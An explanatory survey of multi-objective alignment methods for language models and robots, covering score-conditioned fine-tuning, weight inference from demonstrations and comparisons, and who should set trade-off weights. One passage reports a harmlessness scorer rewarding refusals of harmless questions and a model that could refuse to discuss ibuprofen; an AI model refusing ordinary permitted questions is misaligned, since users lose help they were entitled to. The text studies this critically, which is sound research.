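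Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache while I'm on blood pressure tablets?" A developer has scored the training answers from 0 to 10 for both helpfulness and caution. The table lists the scores requested under each rule, with helpfulness first.

| Weights (helpfulness, caution) | Linear | Circular | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 8, 2 | 9.7, 2.4 | 10, 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 | 7.1, 7.1 | 10, 10 |
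| 0.2, 0.8 | 2, 8 | 2.4, 9.7 | 4, 10 |

Suppose the example answers to questions like this one fall into four groups. Some give a dose and barely mention the risk (9, 3). Some explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some tablets, and suggest asking a pharmacist about alternatives (7, 7). Some only tell the reader to see a doctor (3, 9), and some are vague about everything (5, 5).

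At equal weights, the linear rule sets a target of (5, 5). A model that meets this target gives the vague answer, even though the third-party advice in the (7, 7) answers is better on both objectives. The circular rule's target is close to (7, 7) only because the invented front happens to pass near the rule's quarter circle. The square rule sets a target of (10, 10), which no example reaches.

### Requests with no examples

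A short calculation shows why such a request can fail. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the example writers give answer y to prompt x, and let P(s|x) be the share of their answers with scores s. A model that learns the data perfectly gives an answer with those scores the probability

π(y|x,s) = p(y|x)/P(s|x),

and gives any other answer a probability of zero. If 2% of the examples score (7, 7), a request for (7, 7) reproduces that 2% in their original proportions. If none scores (10, 10), P(s|x) is zero and the formula is undefined. The model still writes something, but the data do not determine what. It might give the (7, 7) answer, or satisfy the request for helpfulness and neglect caution.

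Even when scores vary widely across the dataset, the highest ones may not be attainable for a particular question. The highest helpfulness score may come from a recipe and the highest caution score from a question about poisons, and an answer about ibuprofen may be unable to reach either. High scores on both attributes are also rare when the attributes conflict. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked only 26% of pairs of answers from a fine-tuned model the same way, whereas unrelated scorers would agree on about half.

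Yang, Pan and colleagues found few examples near the front in their own data, so they added a second stage of training. They asked the model for answers with the maximum score on every attribute but one and a random target score on the remaining one, then scored what it wrote. They discarded answers that fell below the 70th percentile on every attribute and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In the medical example, this stage could add answers that score (8, 8) if the model writes some, but it cannot guarantee any that score (10, 10).

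Ambitious requests still worked better than modest ones in the experiments. The circular and square rules gave similar fronts, and both beat the linear rule. The full method, with two rounds of extra training, produced a better front than reinforcement learning with a separate model for each of five weight settings, and took 153 GPU hours compared with 1,477.

### Whether the weights were obeyed

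He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested Rewards-in-Context at 11 weight settings. They compared the order of the results with the order of the weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order. It was 0.91 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.78 for humour and helpfulness. At 0.78, about six of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order, so changing the weights usually, but not always, shifted the balance in the intended direction. The test measured only order, not how much of one attribute was given up to gain more of the other.

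The method that He and colleagues propose scored 1.00 on both pairs. It puts the weights themselves in the prompt and trains with reinforcement learning, which can reward each answer according to those weights, so they don't have to be translated into target scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompt-based methods with methods that build the weights into the model's parameters.

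Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem when they rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training. The Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods based on reinforcement learning. Its model had learned to produce answers that would get particular scores from the reward models used in training, and other reward models for the same attributes scored those answers differently.

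One of the training scorers also affected every method by giving high harmlessness scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new scorer penalised these refusals. If the caution scorer in the medical example had the same fault, a model correctly following a request for (4, 10) could refuse to discuss ibuprofen at all, leaving a user who wanted careful advice with none.

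### UC-MOA: a token instead of scores

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that language models often interpret numbers poorly, so they replace the target scores with a single token that stands for one of ten utility functions. Each function is a small neural network whose output never decreases when a score rises. They train the ten networks to differ from one another, then add a small term so that any increase in a score raises the output. Since the functions need not be linear, one of them could favour a policy like C in the driving example.

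The program calculates each example answer's utility under all ten functions and finds its percentile on each, relative to the other answers. It then labels the answer with the function on which its percentile is highest. For example, an answer at the 68th percentile on the second function and lower on the rest becomes an example for the second. The model then learns by ordinary fine-tuning to write the answer given the prompt and the token. In this first stage, even a weak answer gets a label, because one of its percentiles must be the highest, so the token indicates the kind of trade-off more reliably than the quality of the answer. Later rounds generate new answers and keep only the better ones.

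The program converts a user's weights into target scores, for example with a linear rule, and then picks the function that gives those targets the highest utility. This step compares raw utilities, whereas the labelling compares percentiles, so they can choose different functions. Suppose one function gives almost every answer a utility between 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives utilities between 0.2 and 0.7. A target with a utility of 0.82 under the first function and 0.70 under the second is near the bottom of the first range and at the top of the second. Labelling would choose the second function, but comparing raw utilities selects the first. Alternatively, users can rate a few answers, and the program picks the function that best matches their ratings.

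Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the assistant task, with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as attributes, and on a task of summarising Reddit posts. They compared their method with Rewards-in-Context, reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, and Rewarded Soups, which blends the parameters of separately trained models. They report better fronts than these baselines on the six pairs of attributes they tested. Training on the assistant task took 11.3 GPU hours with two extra rounds, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context. Five utility functions gave a slightly narrower front than ten, and 15 brought little further gain.

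In a blind comparison, 12 people judged which answer better combined humour and helpfulness, and they preferred UC-MOA's answers to those of Rewards-in-Context in 46 of 60 votes. The result is encouraging for UC-MOA's quality, but the votes covered only five prompts, so they are not 60 independent judgements. The comparison also did not test whether the answers changed properly when a user's weights changed.

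The evidence that the model follows the token in its prompt is weaker. With the token for the ninth function, the answers had an average normalised utility of 0.68 under that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 under the other nine. This fits the claim, but answers might score highly under the ninth function whatever the token. A stronger test would use each token in turn and check that utility rises under the matching function. The paper also proves that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal in a sense that covers whole distributions of outcomes, but the proof assumes that the model already maximises the expected utility for each token, which fine-tuning on examples does not ensure.

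*Steerable by Design* (2026) moves further from fixed lists of attributes. Its model, Mancelle-3B, trains on signals extracted from each reply. When the model is used, a program computes the signal from a description or examples of the desired concept. The paper's SteerLM-style baseline is fine-tuned on about 361,000 conversations with attribute levels in the prompt.

### Who makes each judgment

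People make value judgments at several points before a user touches a control.

| Judgment | SteerLM | Rewards-in-Context | UC-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attributes exist | Researchers, from Open Assistant's list | Researchers, from available reward models | Researchers, from available reward models |
| How an answer scores | Human raters, then a model trained on their ratings | Reward models | Reward models, then ten utility functions |
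| What a setting requests | The person who sets the scores | A formula chosen by researchers | The rule that selects a utility function |

Dong and colleagues did not include hate speech or personal information among the controls because they always wanted both to be absent. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses a scale of 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 9, so the same number can mean a different request. An attribute's name may also be broader than what its scorer measures. Lee and colleagues note that their humour scorer, the same classifier used in UC-MOA, favours brief, casual replies over long explanations.

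The person affected by the weights may never see them. The developer of a medical assistant could fix the weights for everyone, let doctors set them, or let each patient choose. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead has a program predict suitable weights for each prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest giving users only some of the controls unless they can show an acceptable use for the rest, since a malicious user could ask for toxic or violent answers. Yang, Pan and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters for the same reason.

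A developer might therefore let patients adjust the weights but keep the requested caution score at 7 or above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the square rule's request would change from (10, 4) to (10, 7). No example answer has those scores either, so the developer would still have to check what the model writes when given them.

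## Finding a person's weights from behaviour or comparisons

Controls based on weights or target scores require a person to supply the numbers, and few people know theirs. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) gives the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but cannot tell whether profit's weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. A small error can matter because the best policy changes abruptly at some weights. A program can instead estimate the weights from what the person does, or by showing them pairs of outcomes and asking which they prefer.

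### From behaviour back to weights

Lu and colleagues take the first route with a method called Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI). It assumes known objectives and a demonstrator who maximises a weighted sum of them, at least approximately. It has five steps:

1. Train an agent to act well for many different weights.
2. Draw weights at random, let the agent play an episode with them, and record its total reward on each objective.
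3. Add small errors to 75% of the records, to imitate imperfect behaviour.
4. Train a second network to predict the weights from the recorded totals.
5. Give this network the demonstrator's totals and read off the estimated weights.

The first agent turns weights into behaviour, and the second network learns to infer the weights from behaviour. The agent generates all the training examples, so the demonstrator has to supply very little. However, the program needs a reward function for every objective to score the demonstrator.

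Older methods guess the weights, train an agent for that guess, compare its totals with the demonstrator's and adjust the guess. They must repeat this training for every new demonstrator, whereas a trained DWPI network gives an estimate in under a second. Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with two such methods, the projection method and multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL), on three small simulated tasks.

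The first was a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a convex Pareto front. Each of its ten treasures is the best choice for a known range of weights, and an estimate was correct if it fell within that range. DWPI was correct for all ten treasures, both with optimal demonstrations and with demonstrators who took one or two unnecessary steps. The projection method scored 80% with optimal demonstrations and 90% with flawed ones, and MWAL scored 90% and 80%. These scores are only one or two treasures below DWPI's.

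The second task, Traffic, has five objectives, including speed, obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions. A demonstrator who always played safe had weights of (0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.44, 0.01), and DWPI estimated them as (0.04, 0.45, 0.04, 0.44, 0.03). In seven of eight tests on Traffic, MWAL put at least 98% of the weight on saving time, whose true weight was never above 12%.

DWPI had more trouble with Item Gathering, where an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent that pursues only the red ones. A "cooperative", a "fair" and a "generous" demonstrator had true weights of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11 on collecting red items. DWPI's estimates from optimal demonstrations were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09, so it hardly distinguished the three demonstrators. Perhaps the different weights led to similar behaviour. DWPI's mean squared error on this task was still 86% lower than the projection method's.

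The tests with flawed demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem. The errors in step 3 were also unnecessary steps, so the network had trained on the same kind of flaw it was later tested on. Human drivers make other kinds of errors, such as misjudging a gap or forgetting a turning. All the demonstrators were programs, and Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work.

### What one choice reveals

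Suppose we train DWPI on the driving policies with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The training data then pairs B's scores of (8, 6) with every weight on speed from 0.36 to 0.71. Because the network minimises the squared error, its best estimate is the average of that range, 0.54. It would estimate 0.86 for an owner who drives like A and 0.18 for one who drives like D.

These midpoints depend both on the owner and on how the designer drew the training weights. The same pattern appears in Deep Sea Treasure. The largest treasure is the best choice for any weight on treasure above about 0.5, and DWPI estimated 0.75. Its 100% accuracy therefore means only that it found the right range every time.

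The missing precision matters only when the options change, since B is currently the best policy throughout its range. Suppose a software update adds a policy F that scores (6, 8). F is now the best policy for weights between 0.29 and 0.5, and B is best from 0.5 to 0.71. An owner with a weight of 0.4 used to choose B but would now be better off with F (7.2 against 6.8). With DWPI's estimate of 0.54, this owner would still get B.

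### Demonstrators who cannot state their weights

The weights behind a demonstration also matter when a program uses it to guide training. A recording of D is a good guide for an agent learning to drive cautiously but a bad one for an agent learning to drive fast. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that even demonstrators usually cannot name the weights for which their behaviour is best. Their algorithm, DG-MORL, therefore assigns weights to the demonstrations itself. It is a reinforcement learning method with known rewards and uses demonstrations to speed up training.

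The program calculates each demonstration's return vector and finds the corner weights, where the best demonstration changes. With demonstrations of A, B and D, the corner weights on speed are 4/11 and 5/7, plus the end points 0 and 1. The program then trains the agent at the corner weight where it falls furthest short of the best demonstration. If the agent drives like E at every weight, its shortfall is 5 at a weight of 0, 1.36 at 4/11, 1.71 at 5/7 and 4 at 1, so training would start at 0, with D as the guide.

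When the agent finds a better run than the demonstration, the new run replaces it as the guide. A demonstration of E would therefore no longer limit the agent once the agent had found B. The designer therefore also does not need a demonstration for every policy on the front, whose number nobody knows in advance. Lu and colleagues report that DG-MORL outperformed leading multi-objective algorithms on complex tasks.

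The assigned weights are useful for training but are poor evidence of what a demonstrator wants. If the only demonstrations are A and D, D is best for weights below 0.5. Adding a demonstration of B lowers that limit to 0.36, although D's driver has not changed.

### Asking for comparisons

A program that asks people to compare options can choose which options to show, so it can distinguish people whose demonstrations look the same. An owner who prefers F to B, for example, probably has a weight below 0.5. *MORAL*, by Markus Peschl and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, uses such questions to settle conflicts between several experts.

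The method first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the technique with which ParIRL also begins, on each expert's demonstrations. This gives one inferred reward per expert, so a weight measures how much an expert's reward counts. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task. MORAL then repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of the weights it currently considers possible.
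2. Pick two of the policy's recent runs and ask a person which is better.
3. Update the probability of each possible weight vector.

MORAL starts by treating all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one as equally likely. It takes p(i ≻ j | w), the probability that a person with weights w prefers run i to run j, from Cherukuri and Lala's model with η = 1. In this model, the person is more likely to pick the run with the higher weighted total, w·r(i), where r(i) lists run i's total on each reward. MORAL then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each w by the probability that a person with those weights would give the observed answer, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

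To choose a question, MORAL gives each candidate pair the score

min(E[1 − p(i ≻ j | w)], E[1 − p(j ≻ i | w)]),

where E averages over the current beliefs about w. A high score means that either answer would rule out a good deal. The program picks the best pair it finds among randomly sampled ones, because searching all possible pairs would take too long.

### An update by hand

For simplicity, suppose that the weights apply directly to speed and safety, and that an owner's weight on speed is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. Asking the owner to compare A with D scores 0.50, B with D scores 0.35, and A with B scores 0.28, so the program asks about A and D.

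At a weight of 0.2, A scores 2.8 and D scores 8.2, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^5.4) = 0.0045. At 0.5 the two policies tie and the probability is 0.5. At 0.8 it is 0.9955. If the owner chooses A, the new belief in each weight is the probability at that weight divided by 1.5, the sum of the three probabilities.

| Weight on speed | At the start | After choosing A over D | After also choosing B over A |
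|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.534 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.664 | 0.461 |
| Average weight | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The best next question is now A against B, with a score of 0.49. The last column shows the beliefs if the owner then chooses B. The two answers have practically ruled out 0.2, but 0.5 and 0.8 both remain plausible.

If the owner's true weight were 0.2 and they pressed the wrong button at the first question, that one mistake would cut the probability of the correct weight from 33% to 0.3%. The drop would be even greater with larger rewards, which is why MORAL normalises the experts' rewards.

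The formula for choosing questions also has a flaw, which is that two identical runs get the highest possible score, 0.5. Nobody can predict which one the person will choose, but the answer would contain no information. For the updates, Peschl and colleagues replace the probability with a simpler expression, min(1, exp(w·(r(i) − r(j)))). Using this expression to choose questions would solve the problem, since identical runs would then score zero.

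### The closest policy to all the experts

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the weights a clearer meaning. Let pᵢ(τ) be the probability of a whole run τ according to expert i's inferred reward, where runs with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the policy that maximises the weighted reward plus a bonus for randomness is

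π* = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ D(π(τ) ‖ pᵢ(τ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained policy is therefore the one with the smallest weighted distance from the experts, and wᵢ states how much a departure from expert i counts.

Each divergence equals the expected value of log π minus the expected reward from expert i, plus a constant. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the divergences is the expected value of log π minus the expected weighted reward, plus a constant. Minimising this sum is therefore the same as maximising the expected weighted reward plus the randomness bonus.

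For a single choice, the solution is to multiply the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescale. TORA combines its planners in the same way. An action to which both experts give a very low probability stays unlikely in the compromise.

### Emergency and Delivery

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds. In Emergency, six lost people need help on a six-by-six grid, and a fire extinguisher stands in one corner. The hand-written reward goes up for each step the agent spends at the extinguisher, but not for saving people. MORAL inferred a second reward from 50 demonstrations by a program that saved as many people as possible. A simulated person then answered 25 questions, always preferring the run that saved more people or, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

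The baseline was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method that learns one reward network from comparisons alone.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The two methods saved about the same number of people, but MORAL spent more than three times as long fighting the fire. After ten questions, MORAL already saved everyone consistently, though at that point it spent less time on the fire. The comparison is uneven because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward. It only had to learn how to balance two rewards, while the baseline had to learn from the answers what mattered.

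Delivery has a larger grid, with packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations came from a program that helped people, and another came from a program that cleaned tiles. Both programs tried to avoid the vases. The hand-written reward counted only deliveries. The simulated person preferred whichever run came closer to a target ratio of packages delivered, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1.

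Peschl and colleagues trained a separate policy for every ratio of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with 25 questions each. Most policies matched the requested ratio closely, and few dominated others. This is encouraging because the answers were based on ratios, not on the weighted sum that MORAL assumes. A run with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned fits 1:1:1 as well as a run with five of each. The baseline received 5,000 comparisons for each of three ratios, but it matched them only roughly, and for two of the three it did not learn to avoid the vases.

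When MORAL chose the questions, the policies came closer to the requested ratios as the number of questions grew, but when questions were chosen at random, the result was worse after 50 than after 25. Making 10% of the answers random raised the errors sharply, and further noise raised them less. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL's questions gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. Real people's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random, though, and someone who consistently overlooks safety pushes every estimate in the same direction.

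### A hostile preference-giver

The person answering the questions could also try to make the agent do harm. To test this, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward, kept the two inferred rewards, and gave 25 answers that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the helper would help with probability 0.89, clean with probability 0.10 and break a vase with probability 0.01, while the cleaner would clean with probability 0.89, help with probability 0.10 and break the vase with probability 0.01. Multiplying the experts' probabilities with equal weights gives 0.49 for helping, 0.49 for cleaning and 0.016 for breaking the vase. No other weights that sum to one make a broken vase more likely, so the person answering can choose between helping and cleaning but cannot choose to break the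 vase.

Peschl and colleagues state that this protection requires every reward in the mixture to lead to safe behaviour on its own. Their delivery reward did not meet this condition. In the main experiment, policies with more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward ignores vases. A hostile person could therefore do damage by asking for more deliveries. The inferred rewards may also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, since Peschl and colleagues found that training a new policy on them lowered performance.

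The same mechanism also limits well-meaning users. If both experts always avoid vases, a user who would accept a broken vase to reach an injured person can't get that behaviour by answering questions. A bad habit that all the experts share is just as hard to remove.

MORAL also relies on one person to settle the conflict between the experts. *LEMUR* instead trains many policies, from which each stakeholder can select one. But its teachers have to judge pairs of runs under priorities slightly different from their own, which may be hard for a person who cannot state their weights.

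### Tests with real people

Programs supplied all of MORAL's answers and DWPI's demonstrations. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, tried both demonstrations and comparisons with people. They first trained a weight-conditioned policy for a robot that searches simulated houses for an object, with five objectives including speed, exploration and safety. To infer weights from a demonstration, they kept the policy fixed and looked for the weights that made the demonstrated actions most probable. They also asked people to compare single runs or small groups of runs, and had ChatGPT turn written instructions into weights.

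The next table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated weights and those chosen by experts, where 1 means the same proportions. The last column shows how often people preferred a run made for the given scenario to one made for a different scenario, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Information from people | Similarity | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
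| 500 comparisons of single runs | 0.897 | – |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 1 written instruction | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Equal weights might do as well as the weights inferred from one demonstration. In the example instructions that Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, a scenario with a single priority has a weight of 0.6 on that objective and 0.1 on each of the other four. Equal weights have a similarity of 0.707 with this pattern, the same as the demonstration result. If the test scenarios had similar weights, the demonstration added little to assuming that all objectives matter equally. In line with this, Hwang and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the least concentrated weights, and they suggest that several similar weight vectors can produce the same run.

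Comparing groups of runs worked much better, probably because the difference between two sets of priorities is easier to see in several runs than in one. But Hwang and colleagues assigned the participants scenarios, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child, so the participants were not expressing their own priorities.

More recent studies have the same limitation. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to compare robot routes. Their program samples several possible weight vectors, plans the best route for each, and alters the surroundings so that each comparison reveals more about the person's weights. After six questions, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for delivering food through streets. The better of two other methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference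 on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants found CRED's questions easier to answer.

The true rewards, however, came from the instructions, which told participants to keep the cup away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads. Tung and colleagues suggest that some poor results came from people who did not follow the instructions. If those people were answering according to their own preferences, the study counted their honest answers as errors. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) likewise set the goal for its 21 online workers, asking them to balance realism and vivid colour in magazine covers.

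Assigning participants a goal gives researchers a correct answer to score against. Such studies can show that people are able to communicate a preference through comparisons, but not that a program can discover a preference they already have. A study of people's own preferences would need another measure, such as whether they keep the resulting policy after using it for a while.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not judge behaviour by the designer's objectives. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of robots with each clip's true return displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. A method that includes only the designer's objectives would have to treat such answers as mistakes or as the result of unusual weights.

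Inattention can also distort the estimates. Suppose an owner with a weight of 0.3 on speed compares A with B but notices only their speed. The usual model assumes that the owner weighs both speed and safety, and gives a 5% probability of choosing A. With safety ignored, the probability is 65%, and if the owner chooses A, the program will wrongly infer a high weight on speed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a number for how much the person attends to each objective in each question, with zero removing the objective from the calculation. But the program sets these numbers in advance, so the estimate depends on a guess about attention.

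### What people do and what they value

Economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices "revealed preferences". These can differ from considered preferences, which a person would endorse after reflection and with good information. DWPI recovers revealed preferences at best. It infers the same weights for a driver who speeds out of habit and one who speeds because time matters to them.

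Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* that people preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. People tended to choose the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also varied with the driving situation, which is a problem for any method that assigns each person a single, fixed set of weights.

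An owner might therefore drive like A, believe they drive like B, and be happiest in a car that drives like B. DWPI would accurately infer a weight of 0.86 from the owner's driving and make the car drive like A, which the owner does not want. Asking the owner to compare A and B as a passenger would more likely lead to B. Even so, *STAGE* (2026) starts from the idea that riding in an automated car should feel much like driving it oneself, though it also gives the user a slider to change the style.

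Comparisons come closer to the question a designer wants to ask, but each answer is still a choice made at a particular moment. An owner may choose A when late for work and regret it after a near miss. Repeating the questions at calmer times, or showing people the consequences of their earlier answers, could bring the estimate closer to their considered preferences. If the answers conflict, the designer must decide which to trust, and cannot settle this by collecting more data about the owner's driving.

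## Whose values the learned trade-offs carry

A designer can seem to avoid such decisions by offering people every sensible compromise and letting them choose. Hayes and colleagues recommend something close to this. They think that in important matters, engineers should not be responsible for guessing what a government or a patient would want, as they must when they write a single reward function. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) applies the idea to a fire department. A program computes every Pareto-optimal protocol for what a firefighter should do in each situation, and the department's decision-makers choose one.

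Neither paper claims that this makes the technology free of values, but the further step is tempting:

1. The system offers every efficient compromise between the objectives.
2. The user picks one of them by setting the weights.
3. A compromise carries only the values of the person who picked it.
4. So the designer imposes no values.

There is some truth in this, since discarding dominated policies takes no side. But each of the three premises is weaker than it looks.

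### Compromises between which objectives?

A policy is efficient only relative to a list of objectives, which somebody has to write. Suppose the safety score in the driving example counts only the people inside the car. The next table adds an invented score for bystander safety, where higher is again better.

| Policy | Speed | Occupants' safety | Bystanders' safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 3 |
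| B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 9 |

E leaves cyclists and pedestrians plenty of room, which takes slightly longer and brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. D protects its occupants by swerving onto the pavement whenever another vehicle comes too close. With three objectives, E is Pareto-optimal and has the highest total when the weights are equal. With only the first two, B dominates E, so the system discards E as inefficient.

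No setting of the two original weights selects E. The score w·J has no term for bystanders, so we could make any policy ten times as dangerous to them without changing which policy each setting selects. An owner who worries about pedestrians and raises the "safety" weight gets D, the worst policy for pedestrians.

The demonstrations may protect bystanders by accident. If the recorded drivers all slow down near schools, a policy cloned from their driving will too, just as MORAL's agent avoided vases even when a hostile person wanted them broken. This protection could be lost if the learner is then trained to maximise speed and occupants' safety, because slowing down makes the trip longer. It also depends on who was driving. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, warn that learning from observed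 behaviour may align a program with human habits without making it ethical.

Adding the missing objective fixes this case, if somebody notices it in time. Deschamps and colleagues expect new concerns, such as environmental impact, to emerge after a system is in use, and they knew of no work on reward vectors that can grow. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to involve non-experts in choosing the objectives. Their process starts with a plain-language description of the task, reduces it to fundamental objectives, derives measurable outcomes from these, and only then asks for preferences to fit the weights. Pedestrians could take part in such a process only if somebody invited them.

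### Before the user touches the slider

Even with a complete list of objectives, other design choices affect which compromises the user can reach. Units, rank-order labels and the spread of training weights can change what a given slider position produces. If the demonstrators have similar priorities, the user may be unable to reach A and D. The reference point influences which set of policies the designer considers successful.

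The default setting may matter most. If it is 0.5, every owner who never opens the settings gets B, so the designer has in effect chosen for them. The default may also influence owners who do open the settings. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with technology. After a year in a car that drives like B, an owner may judge A reckless and D timid, and so sincerely choose B.

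Choosing is also difficult. Deschamps and colleagues note that most algorithms leave the user to pick a policy from the front, which is hard when there are more than three objectives and no simple way to plot them. Letting users choose was supposed to empower them, but it also gives them this work. A program that suggests weights would make the choice easier while taking some of it away from them.

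People who give an objective more weight are also not guaranteed a better result on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several reward functions for language models that generate process models. One function gave 60% of the weight to correct syntax, yet the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another function. Adjusting the weights failed completely to control the results with one family of models and worked only partly with another.

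The third premise fails even if the first two hold. Letting the owner decide is itself a judgement about who should decide, and it gives the people on the pavement no say.

### What explicit weights do achieve

A better defence of separate objectives is that they make value choices visible. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If asked why it did not swerve, an agent trained on a single reward could only report that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object that the agent overestimated the risk to the dog, or that the estimate was right but the risk was worth taking. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also describes treating each aspect of alignment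 as a separate objective as promising.

This advantage over a single opaque reward covers only the objectives on the list. The two-slider car never displays the table's column for bystanders, so a pedestrian has no number to dispute. People also need a way to act on what they see, and a pedestrian who could read an owner's settings would still have nowhere to appeal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Explicit weights provide some information about the cost but very little about whom the system is aligned for.

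Explicit weights can also reflect judgments about the wrong thing. The United States allocates donor lungs by a score that adds up weighted attributes of each patient. The weights come from asking stakeholders to compare those attributes. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses means with ends. Stakeholders who compare attributes are judging the mechanism, and the weights do not show them how many patients will live or die under it.

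### Who could set the weights

The candidates differ in what they know, whom they answer to, and how much harm they can do to others.

| Weight-setter | Knowledge | Accountability | Power to harm others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knows how the system responds to weights, but not each user's life | To an employer, customers and courts | Large, since one choice reaches every user |
| User | Knows their own priorities, but less about risks to others | Often none until something goes wrong | Mostly to people nearby |
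| Affected public | Knows the risks it bears, but less about what is feasible | Weak, unless some body speaks for it | To minorities whom it outvotes |
| Regulator | Sees records from many makers, but reacts slowly | To courts and elected governments | Large, since an error applies everywhere |
| Another program | Only what it can measure | None of its own | Large and fast if it controls many systems |

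Often one person knows most about a trade-off and someone else bears its risks. A car's owner knows what ten minutes are worth on a given morning, but a cyclist bears part of the danger. This is a reason to divide the decisions between a public body and the owner. The public body could decide which objectives must be included and how much protection other people are owed, and the owner could choose freely within those limits.

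When a program sets the weights, people still make the value judgements behind them, but at a different point in the design. *MLREF* (2026) prompts a language model to select reward terms and assign their weights. The prompt advises balanced magnitudes so that no single term dominates, a judgement about priorities that the researchers made in advance. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), an outer process learns when to change the priorities among lower-level objectives, much as AMOR's higher-level policy adjusts a robot's weights during a movement. But somebody has to supply the high-level goal that the outer process serves. *Value engineering for autonomous agents*, a position paper, concludes that a human team is always responsible for which values a program encodes and what they mean.

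### How people set weights in practice

Engineers still often set weights by trial and error. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes unstructured trial and error as the prevailing approach in simulations of how people move their arms when they use a computer. Too much weight on effort made the simulated person fail the task, but in some tests, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. When a weight has so little effect on behaviour, it matters little who sets its exact value.

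Zilberstein and colleagues studied the allocation of donor hearts, where it matters a great deal whose values the trade-offs reflect. With clinical experts, they chose six objectives for the whole system and scaled each from 0 to 1. They then asked people to compare pairs of outcomes, such as one with more life years gained and another with more transplants for disadvantaged patients. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each.

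| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
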